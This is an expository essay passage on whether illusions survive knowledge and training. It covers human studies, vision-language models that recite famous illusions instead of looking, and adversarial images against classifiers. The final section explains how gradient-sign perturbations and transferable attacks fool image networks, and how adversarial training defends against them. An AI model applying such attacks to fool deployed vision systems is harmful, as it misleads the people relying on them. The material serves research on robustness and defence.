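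Weak correlations between illusions are compatible with a modest effect of ability. If ability correlates at 0.3 with each of two illusions, and nothing else connects them, the illusions will correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which a study of 30 people could easily miss. But a large protective effect on every illusion would be hard to miss, and Coren and Porac's results suggest that the effect of ability doesn't have a consistent direction.

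### People who read medical images for a living

Radiologists spend years judging the size of things in misleading surroundings. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and reporting radiographers with 107 students, mostly of psychology, medicine or radiography. They used four illusions:

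- the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones;
- the Ponzo illusion, in which the upper of two lines looks longer because of converging lines around them;
- the Müller-Lyer illusion;
- Shepard's tables.

On each scored trial, one shape really was larger, but the illusion made the other one look larger. The true difference ranged from 2% to 18% for the circles and tables and from 4% to 36% for the lines. People had to pick the larger or longer shape, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

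The experts were right on 49% of Ebbinghaus trials and the students on 29%. On the Ponzo illusion, the figures were 61% and 52%. On the Müller-Lyer illusion, the groups did equally well when the true difference was 20% or less, but at 28% and above the experts were right 96% of the time and the students 87%. Either a slightly weaker illusion or fewer careless errors could explain that pattern. The groups did not differ on Shepard's tables. *Correction* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) fixed a table that had swapped the descriptions of the Müller-Lyer and Shepard illusions, which doesn't affect these results.

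The Ebbinghaus gap is large, but even the experts got about half of those trials wrong. It is also unclear whether their training caused the gap. They averaged 12 years' experience, with a wide spread, yet neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted how well an expert did. If training caused the gap, more training would probably help more, unless the whole benefit comes early.

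The experts were also older, at 36 on average compared with 22 or 23 for the students, although age did not predict performance. The student group had a larger share of women, and men did better on the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions. Wincza and colleagues tested 28 of the 44 experts at a table in a corridor at a radiology congress, while most participants in the study sat in a cubicle. They also excluded 46 people who did badly on trials where the illusion pointed to the right answer, including 15 experts, about a quarter of the experts tested.

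People with unusual eyesight might also be more likely to become radiologists. Wincza and colleagues checked for this by comparing radiography students with psychology students and found no difference, but with only 12 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. A better study would test the same people before and after their training.

Wincza and colleagues suggest that experts learn to focus on the relevant part of an image and ignore what surrounds it. This would explain why the radiologists did better on the Ebbinghaus illusion, where the misleading circles are separate from the target, but no better on Shepard's tables, which have no misleading surroundings. But this kind of focus may not require years of training. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) had people spend five minutes reporting either the fine details or the overall shape of a series of figures. Among 306 participants,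 those who had focused on details then saw a weaker Müller-Lyer illusion than a control group, and those who had focused on overall shapes saw a stronger one. The radiologists may have had the same visual processing as everyone else but a different habit of attention.

### Minutes and days of practice

Looking at an illusion for a while weakens it. In *Illusion decrement in intersecting line figures* (1972), Coren and Girgus had people inspect four illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, and tested them every minute. All four illusions weakened significantly within five minutes, and at the same rate. In *The assessment of components involved in illusion formation*, Girgus, Coren and colleagues extended the practice to ten minutes a day for five days, using two forms of the Müller-Lyer figure. The illusion weakened and then levelled off in both forms, but it remained stronger in the one that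 gave neighbouring lines more opportunity to interfere with each other early in visual processing. The researchers inferred that practice changes the cognitive part of the illusion but not this early interference.

A few minutes of practice can remove differences in illusion strength that seem to take years to develop. The Müller-Lyer illusion is usually stronger in children than in adults. Girgus, Coren and Fraenkel, in *Levels of perceptual processing in the development of visual illusions*, tested 160 people aged 7, 9, 11 and 21 and found this difference at first, but it disappeared within two and a half minutes of testing.

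Feedback can also weaken illusions. In *Nonequivalent roles for motor and visual feedback*, visual feedback on people's judgements reduced the Müller-Lyer illusion by 38%, while feedback from adjusting the line by hand alone reduced it by 17%. Parker (1962), in *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining*, found evidence that whether the illusion declines with practice may depend on how it is measured.

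More recent experiments have used the tilt illusion, in which a patch of stripes seems to lean away from the stripes around it. Jeong, Han and Choi (2024), in *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, asked people to turn the central patch until it looked vertical or horizontal. Twenty students practised for five days, with feedback on every trial. Those who practised with the surrounding stripes saw a weaker illusion afterwards, while those who practised on the central patch alone also improved, but less.

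In a second experiment, 14 new students practised with the surrounding stripes at one angle, and the researchers then tested them at that angle and at its mirror image. The illusion weakened at the trained angle but did not change significantly at the other. The evidence that the change differed between the two angles is borderline (*p* = 0.048), and the sample is small, so this result alone would not establish that the learning is specific to the trained angle.

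Zhang and Li (2020), in *Improved fidelity of orientation perception*, had already found something similar without giving any feedback. They showed people two striped patches in quick succession, one with surrounding stripes and one without, and asked whether the second was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. They varied the angle between the patches and measured the illusion's strength as the size of the angle at which the two looked parallel.

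Ten people did 672 trials a day for five days. The illusion fell from 4.02° to 2.14° and was still 2.14° four months later. The participants also got better at seeing small differences in angle, but that alone doesn't explain the weaker illusion, because across 20 people in two experiments, those who improved most at this were not the ones whose illusion shrank most.

### Does the line look different, or does the answer change?

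Someone who learns that their answers are always off in the same direction can correct them without seeing anything differently. Firestone and Scholl's distinction between perception and judgement therefore applies to training as well as to beliefs. Coren and Girgus interpreted the effect of practice as a change in judgement, while Jeong and colleagues interpreted the effect they found as a change in perception.

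Jeong and colleagues' participants could have been using a strategy, although the researchers rule this out because the improvement was limited to the trained surround. The two surrounds leaned in opposite directions, so they would have distorted the central patch in opposite directions. Feedback could have taught people a rule such as "when the outer stripes lean left, turn the middle a little further". That rule would help with the trained surround but not with its mirror image, which is the pattern the researchers found.

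Zhang and Li's evidence is better. Their participants received no feedback, so they could not learn from the experimenter that their answers were wrong. The patch with the surround appeared first or second at random, so a tendency to use both answer keys equally often would not have reduced the measured illusion either.

The pattern of transfer is also hard to explain as a change in answers. In a second experiment, ten other people trained with the centre at 55° and the surround at 100°. Zhang and Li then turned the centre to 145° and left the surround alone, which reversed the direction in which the illusion shifts the centre's apparent angle. If people had learnt to shift their answers in one direction, they would have done worse, but the illusion had weakened about as much as it had in the trained figure. They also hadn't learnt to judge every centre as closer in angle to its surround.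 That would have worked equally well with a new surround, but the illusion had weakened significantly less there.

Another six people trained by judging the size of the central patch, never its tilt, so they had no reason to change how they answered questions about tilt. After training, their tilt illusion was 2.12°, about the level that others had reached by practising on tilt. Five people who had trained by judging the brightness of small dots while ignoring the stripes still had an illusion of 3.97°. These groups are tiny, and Zhang and Li did not measure their illusions beforehand. Still, together with the pattern of transfer, these results make it likely that training changes how the stripes look.

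Zhang and Li suggest that training may weaken the connections between the brain cells that respond to the centre and those that respond to the surround, or that people may learn to suppress the surround. They did not record brain activity, so both suggestions are speculative. Weakening the connections would partly repair the faulty stage, but Zhang and Li leave open whether a lasting change would interfere with how people see other things.

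It is harder to tell whether radiologists' perception has changed. Wincza and colleagues told participants to answer from their first impression and not to try to see through the illusions. They excluded people who failed the trials where the illusion was helpful, which would also have removed anyone who simply chose the shape that looked smaller. But people who corrected their answers more subtly, or who habitually attended only to the centre, could still have passed that check.

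### How far the gains carry

Practice on one figure carries over to others that resemble it. Porac and Coren, in *Transfer of illusion decrement*, report that how much of the benefit of inspecting one version of the Müller-Lyer figure carries over to the next depends on how similar the two look. Being aware of the differences between the figures did not affect the amount carried over, which suggests that people weren't deliberately applying a rule. In Zhang and Li's experiments, the benefit persisted when the centre changed and even when the illusion's direction was reversed, but much of it depended on keeping the same surround.

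This makes a broad benefit from radiology training surprising. Practice over thousands of trials with one set of stripes carries over only partly to the same stripes at another angle, so years of reading scans would not obviously help with circles and converging lines. Radiologists see much more varied images than people in these experiments, and varied practice may carry over more widely. But a general habit of ignoring surroundings, or a difference that existed before training, would explain the result at least as well. People's susceptibility to one illusion is also only weakly correlated with their susceptibility to others, so one improvement is unlikely to protect against all of them.

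Knowledge carries over to new figures more easily than practice does, but it changes people's answers, not how the lines look to them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone quote, advises people to mistrust their impression of a line's length whenever it has fins. Someone who follows this rule can, without practice, avoid being fooled by any such figure they recognise. But a person who knows only the textbook arrows may not recognise the version made of faces in profile, and would then have no reason to measure the lines.

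## Do AI vision models keep reporting illusions after being told the truth?

Vision-language models often report that the longer-looking line in a Müller-Lyer drawing is longer, and they may keep doing so after someone tells them the lines are equal. A model may represent one line as longer when it processes the picture. Or it may recognise a famous drawing and repeat what people say about it, which would not be evidence of an encapsulated failure.

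Watanabe tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and tried to separate these explanations by drawing each of 25 illusions in a normal version, a reversed version and a control. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the reversed version had the arrowheads swapped, so that the other line should look longer, and the control had no arrowheads. Watanabe drew each version four times, in different colours, sizes and positions, which made 300 images.

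The models faced every image with eight kinds of instruction, described here for the Müller-Lyer lines:

1. a false statement that the line which should look shorter is slightly longer, followed by the question of which line looks longer;
2. the same question with no comment;
3. a warning not to be fooled by appearances;
4. the question of which line is *actually* longer;
5. a statement that the figure is an illusion;
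6. the kind of illusion;
7. its name;
8. the truth, that the lines are equal, followed by the question of which looks longer even so.

Both models worked with reasoning switched off and on, and gave 460,800 one-word answers in total.

When asked about the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Sonnet gave it 0.4% of the time without reasoning and 0.6% with it, and Haiku gave it 13% and 3% of the time. When asked about appearance, the models gave answers that matched the illusion 71% to 89% of the time, even after they had been told the truth. Only the warning reduced illusion answers to these questions; telling the models that the figure was an illusion, or what it was called, did not.

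### Counting the direction of the answers

Those last percentages may be too high, because "even so, which line looks longer?" invites a model to pick a line. A model might also just like the word "top". Watanabe therefore ignored the answers of "same" and calculated what share of the rest matched the illusion, across the normal and reversed drawings together:

D = illusion side ÷ (illusion side + other side)

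Suppose a model sees each drawing 100 times. In the normal drawing, the illusion favours the top line, and the model answers "top" 70 times, "bottom" 10 times and "same" 20 times. In the reversed drawing, the illusion favours the bottom line, and the model answers "bottom" 50 times, "top" 30 times and "same" 20 times. Leaving out the "same" answers, the model chose the illusion side 120 times and the other side 40 times, so D = 120/160 = 0.75. A model that always answered "top" would score 100/200 = 0.5.

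With reasoning on, Sonnet's average D was 0.81 for the neutral question and 0.85 after it was told the truth. For illusions tested with a yes-or-no question, such as whether two lines look parallel, Watanabe instead took the share of answers that matched the illusion on the illusion images and subtracted the share on the control images. On one measure or the other, 16 of the 25 illusions still affected Sonnet's answers after it was told the truth.

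False information did not override the illusion either. On control images, Sonnet mostly agreed with the false statement, choosing the stated side in about 84% of the answers that named a side. On illusion images, it mostly named the side the illusion favors, contradicting the statement.

### A learnt rule could produce the same answers

A high D means that the model's answers depend on the picture, but the model may still be perceiving the picture correctly. If it has learnt that the line with inward-pointing heads looks longer to people, it can find those heads in each drawing and name the line that has them, so its answer switches when the drawing is reversed.

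The control images show that something like this happens. In the Fraser spiral, people see a spiral where there are only circles. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern are still images that seem to move. Watanabe's controls for these four figures should not produce these effects, but the models reported the effects at least 90% of the time. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning named the illusion and its "typical" answer before giving that answer.

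The models differed on a fifth figure, the rotating snakes. Both nearly always reported rotation in the control, which people see as still. But the direction people see the snakes turn depends on the order of the light and dark patches. When Sonnet with reasoning named a direction, it followed that order 99% of the time. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the order.

Reasoning also made Haiku's answers more like human ones. After Haiku was told the truth, its D was 0.55 without reasoning (close to chance) and 0.77 with it. If its vision encoder were producing the illusion, one would expect the effect without reasoning too. The difference is easier to explain if Haiku needs to reason to recognise the figure and recall what people see, although reasoning may also help a model report what its encoder has picked up.

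Some answers are hard to explain by recall. Without reasoning, Haiku almost always chose the wrong side in the colour contrast illusion, the opposite of the textbook answer. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on random choice, reports that in the Ebbinghaus illusion, Kimi-k2.5 a few times picked the dot among the *larger* circles and explained that the dot looked larger. In both cases the surroundings seem to have influenced the model, but not in the way they influence people.

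Even excellent answers about physical facts don't establish that a model compared the parts of the figure. In Watanabe's two-sided illusions, the correct answer was always "same", so a model could get it right just by recognising the figure. Watanabe also tested whether the models could detect a real difference of 10%, and all except Haiku without reasoning nearly always could, but those drawings had no arrowheads or other misleading elements. Testing whether a model compares the lines requires putting arrowheads on lines that really are unequal.

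### Illusions where there are none

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested vision models on ten images that resembled well-known illusions but were not illusions. One had Müller-Lyer arrows of obviously different lengths, and another replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models of the time, treated most of the images as the illusions they resembled. When the prompt called the image a visual illusion, the models did this for all or nearly all of them.

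Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, added human participants and asked separately how things were and how they looked. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. On the fake versions of the illusions they had answered correctly, GPT-4o got both questions right only 14.3% of the time, while people always did. GPT-4o usually said that the shapes in the fakes looked different but were the same, which is true of the famous figure but not of the fake. Claude 3.5 did even worse on the fakes, but it did almost as badly when the misleading elements were removed, so recall of the famous figure can't be its only problem.

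Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of this kind, VI-Probe, in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*. They made inverted versions of 27 illusions, in which the correct answer flips, for example by making equal lines unequal. They did this at ten strengths, and made matching controls without the misleading elements. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered two opposite questions, such as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different. Random guessing would score 25%.

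GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the inverted ones. On the controls it scored 96.6% and 52.2%. Its low score on the inverted illusions is therefore partly ordinary poor eyesight, since it missed about half of the changes even in plain drawings. Sun and colleagues allow for this by dividing the fall on the illusions by the fall on the controls:

(91.72 − 4.45) ÷ (96.55 − 52.24) ≈ 1.97

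The drop was about twice as large when the picture resembled a famous illusion. GPT-5 scored between 0% and 5% however strong the change was, even at strengths where people noticed it about 95% of the time.

| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% |
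| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.5% | 32.7% | 93.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% |

Larger models did not consistently score better. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the smallest did best on the inverted illusions and the middle one did worst. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, scores rose from 14.1% at 3 billion parameters to 23.9% at 32 billion, then fell to 17.8% at 72 billion. Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger models rely more on memory. GPT-5's results fit that conclusion, but the small models' better scores do not always mean better vision. GPT-5-Nano called plain shapes of equal size different most of the time, and a model with that bias will score well whenever "different" is the right answer.

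When the shapes in the size illusions were equal, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91% without the misleading elements around them but only 26% with them. Sun and colleagues take its results as a sign that it relies more on the image than on memory. If so, the illusion may really fool it, although the questions didn't ask which shape it thought was larger.

### Why recall is a different fault

Someone who has memorised that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, and says so without looking, will be right about the textbook figure and wrong about an altered one whose lines differ in length. Their eyes may work perfectly well, but they have let what they know replace what they see. This is nearly the reverse of cognitive impenetrability, where knowledge fails to change what someone sees. A more capable model may make this mistake more often, because it knows more famous figures. However, it should be possible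 to correct the mistake by telling the model to look at the image, whereas no instruction would remove a false output from the vision encoder.

Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what was visible. GPT-5's score rose from 2% to 66% on the inverted size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals, where the shapes are equal. Its score on plain equal shapes stayed at 100%. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's vision is good enough when it doesn't rely on memory.

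That conclusion seems too generous. A model that called every illusion-like figure "different" would score 100% on the inverted images and 0% on the originals, and GPT-5 came closer to that than to telling the two kinds apart. It may have taken the instruction as a hint that the usual answer was wrong. Or the surroundings may fool GPT-5 as they fool people, which showed only when it stopped reciting from memory that the shapes were equal. In either case, the instruction greatly changed its answers, so what GPT-5 was told could affect its original mistake.

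Sun and colleagues also showed the models arrowheads with no lines between them and asked whether the two lines were equal. GPT-5 answered yes every time. It had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't say that there were no lines, but it is hard to see how misperceiving a line's length could explain its answer when no lines were shown.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash models, mainly Gemini 3 Flash, on images from VI-Probe. Without tools, accuracy was nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones. Even when the model used drawing tools to put a straight line beside a visibly curved one, it often still reported that the curved line was straight.

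Photographs are less likely to trigger a memorised answer, though they test something different. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 650 real scenes that mislead people, such as a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at detecting what was really there from 64% to 68%, but lowered the largest Qwen3.5 model's from 68% to 65%. Larger models were again not reliably more accurate, as a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 9 billion.

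### A figure that models can't name

If models are answering from recall, one remedy is to test them on an illusion that hardly anyone has written about. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots some distance to its right. Viewers have to say which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot, but the average choice of 131 people fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people answered correctly. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were right in 2 of 299 trials. None of the models asked to name the figure could do so.

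The top dot was a poor choice of correct answer because every possible error was downwards, so any model that erred had to err in the same direction as people. The shared direction is therefore not evidence of a shared illusion. On the study's scale, where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error, random guessing would average 5. Three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. The other two scored 6.0 and 7.8, which is further off than guessing would explain, but also further off than people, who averaged 4.15.

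The most useful part of the study examined the internal representations of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple statistical readout of the vision encoder's output recovered the line's angle to within about 2° and the correct dot to within about 0.6 of a dot. The model's own answers, counting from the top, were off by 4.2 dots. So the encoder's output contained the information, but the language model failed to use it.

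The researchers then estimated which digit the language model favoured at each of its 64 layers. The correct answer, "1", led in the middle layers, and "5" replaced it in the late ones. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the late layers overwrite a correct perception with the kind of answer people give. But "1" might have led for another reason, such as being a common digit, so they recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle of the column.

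Telling Qwen that the figure was an illusion, or telling it to ignore its prior knowledge, made no real difference. Neither did 390 unrelated preambles. Telling it which dot was correct brought its average answer to 1.35. This could mean that the correct information reached the faulty stage, or that the model repeated what it had just read.

The same pattern appears when models count things in altered pictures of familiar objects, such as the legs on a five-legged dog. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the true one. In 50% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 62% for a 7-billion-parameter one, the true number was strongly readable from a middle layer before the familiar number replaced it. This is better evidence of recall overriding sight than the column of dots, because the wrong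 answer is known to be the one that memory supplies.

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) traced how a hint changes a model's answer. They used the duck-rabbit drawing, over which Churchland and Fodor had disagreed, and newly generated pictures of the same kind. Rotating the picture changed how many parts of it the model represented as duck or as rabbit. A verbal hint, such as the answer's first letter, also changed the answer, but only about 3% of its effect came from changing what the model looked for in the image. Most of the effect came from how the model processed the text.

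A direct test of misperception would combine these methods. As Zhang and Li did with tilted stripes, researchers could vary the true lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines in small steps and find the point at which a model reports them as equal. A model relying on recall should report "equal" over a wide range of lengths. One that misperceives should do so when the line with outward-pointing heads is longer. Researchers could then train a readout of length on plain lines only and apply it to the encoder's output for lines with arrowheads. If the readout made the same error, the error would arise in the encoder, and a larger language model could at best compensate for it. An accurate readout would mean that the encoder passes on the right lengths and the language model processes them incorrectly.

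## Why do adversarial images work, and do larger vision models resist them?

When a model responds to a famous illusion, it is hard to tell whether it has misperceived the picture or is repeating what people say about it. Adversarial images largely avoid this problem. If an attacker changes the pixels of an ordinary cat photograph and a model labels the result a toaster, the model has no well-known answer to recall, because nobody has written about that image. For a very simple model, researchers can also calculate exactly what the attack does.

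A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Here the inputs *x* are the brightness values in an image and *b* is a constant. The classifier answers "cat" if the score *s* is positive and "toaster" if it is negative. An attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight, so the total shift is

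ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight is 0.01 in size and ε is 4/255 of the brightness range, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6. Classifiers commonly turn the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 5 means 99.3% confidence that the picture shows a cat. Without changing any value by more than 1.6% of its range, the attack lowers that score to −18.6, which means near certainty that the picture shows a toaster.

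Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If the attacker tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to add or subtract ε, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 0.06. The deliberate attack moves the score nearly 400 times as far because all its changes push the score in the same direction.

This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear classifier that could tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised this to 99%. The budget, a quarter of the range from black to white, was much larger than in the example above, but people could still read the digits easily.

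### From a linear classifier to a deep network

A deep network doesn't have one weight per pixel, but its gradient can play the same part. The loss *J* measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each input rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*J*)

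The loss then rises by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, just as the linear score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attack changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a photograph, although it moved each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. One network for handwritten digits got 89.4% of attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

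Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. But an image made to fool one network often fools others, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on different images. An attacker can therefore build the image on their own network and use it against someone else's.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected that they were too nonlinear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, and this near-linearity lets small changes add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by dividing the space of images into regions within which a network is exactly linear. If the explanation were strictly true, a photograph and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They did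 not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

That result refutes the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version could still be true. Neighbouring regions may have similar slopes, and an attack only needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction from one region to the next.

Neither version implies that the weakness is permanent. A deep network can give the same answer for all images close to a training image and still give different answers to different images, which a shallow linear model can't do, but ordinary training doesn't require this. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger digit network on attacked images as well as normal ones, its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel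 out.

When it answers, though, an image classifier is about as closed to outside information as a processing stage can be. It takes in only pixels, so nobody can tell it that the picture is a fake.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a fooled classifier has often learnt patterns that do predict the right label. They call these patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them. People can't make sense of these patterns.

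A made-up example shows how such a pattern could be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that each of 10,000 inputs is on average 0.03 above its overall mean in pictures of cats and 0.03 below it in pictures of toasters, and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single input is almost useless for telling the two apart. But the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 above its overall mean for cats and 300 below it for toasters, with a standard deviation of only 100, so a classifier that checks which side of the mean the sum falls on is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker lowers every input by 0.06, the sum for cat pictures averages 300 below the mean, and the classifier gets 99.9% of them wrong. The classifier relied on a real pattern, but the attacker could reverse it by changing each input by far less than its random variation.

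In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a model would give them a particular wrong label, then used that label for each picture in a new training set. A dog altered to make the model answer "cat" was labeled a cat. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that only non-robust features predicted the labels in one version of this dataset. Yet a new model trained on such data could classify unaltered pictures. If the alterations had been meaningless, it would have had no way to learn what real cats look like. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a model with some resistance to attack.

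Researchers dispute how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that the datasets used features extracted from supervised models, which learn by matching pictures to labels. If the patterns were as useful as normal visual features, a model should learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks exploit "bugs or blind spots" in one set of weights rather than predictive patterns.

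Both kinds of attack could exist. Shared patterns in the data would explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, whereas a quirk of one network's weights would probably not carry over. Neither kind requires a permanently encapsulated stage. Networks learn to use non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues changed what a network learnt by changing its training data. Retraining could also remove a quirk of the weights, although it might introduce others.

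### Limits from geometry and data

In the made-up example, no classifier of any size could have done better, because lowering every cat input by 0.06 makes the cat pictures statistically identical to the toaster pictures. If small changes could do this to real photographs, adversarial examples would be unavoidable. But people can still recognise the cat in most attacked photographs, so most of these attacks leave enough evidence for a correct answer. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued for a milder limit, that learning to resist attacks takes more data than learning to classify.

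Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently places in a category, such as "cat". To sample this set, they repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to the category. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in.

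The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs sorted into ten categories, with 3,072 values per photograph. The images an ordinary network assigned to one category varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of the same thing varied in about 10. On this account, the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so a photograph of a dog is never far from it. In a simplified model of the geometry, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

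Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust networks' categories had about 250. A few samples from these networks were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer, while samples from fragile networks looked like noise. The researchers conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their categories are about as narrow as human ones.

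The sampling method may partly produce the correlation, which weakens it as evidence. If a network is easy to fool, a small adjustment to the starting noise is enough, and the finished sample is still mostly noise. Random noise varies in every direction, so a fragile network will get a very high count whatever makes it fragile. High dimensionality may still be what causes the attacks to work, but the counts do not establish this. Nor is the dimensionality fixed, since it was far lower in the robust networks, although nobody had trained them to reduce it.

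### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training, which presents the network with attacked images and trains it to answer them correctly. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label for image *x*, and *L* is the loss. The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget, that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. For a linear classifier, the worst-case change in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so minimizing the loss favors shrinking weights that contribute little. For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates the solution with a few gradient steps for each image.

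Those extra steps take a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training require nine times as much.

Robust networks also do worse on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of a set of 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the average loss was 8.5 points. This figure is the most reliable because the two models in every ImageNet comparison had the same architecture.

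The protection may not extend to other kinds of alteration. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained three networks on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric shapes. After training, the networks handled new arrangements of shapes but not new colours.

### Ordinary scaling

Larger, ordinarily trained models do resist some alterations better. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against changes such as overlaid shapes, blur and shifts in artistic style. They measured attack success as the share of a model's correctly classified images that it got wrong after the change. On average, attack success was 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. The larger models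 also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly overlap.

Training on more images did not always make a model more robust. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues think this is because DINOv2's creators chose its images more carefully. People also remained far ahead of the models on the overlaid shapes. Six volunteers sorted the pictures into ten categories with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the models got much worse as difficulty increased.

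But the alterations in this study were visible and weren't optimised against a particular model's weights. Ordinary scaling seems to offer no protection against alterations that are. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from 400 million examples, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. One version gets 76.6% of them right, but it got none right when Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked it with a budget of 4/255 in *Double Visual Defense*.

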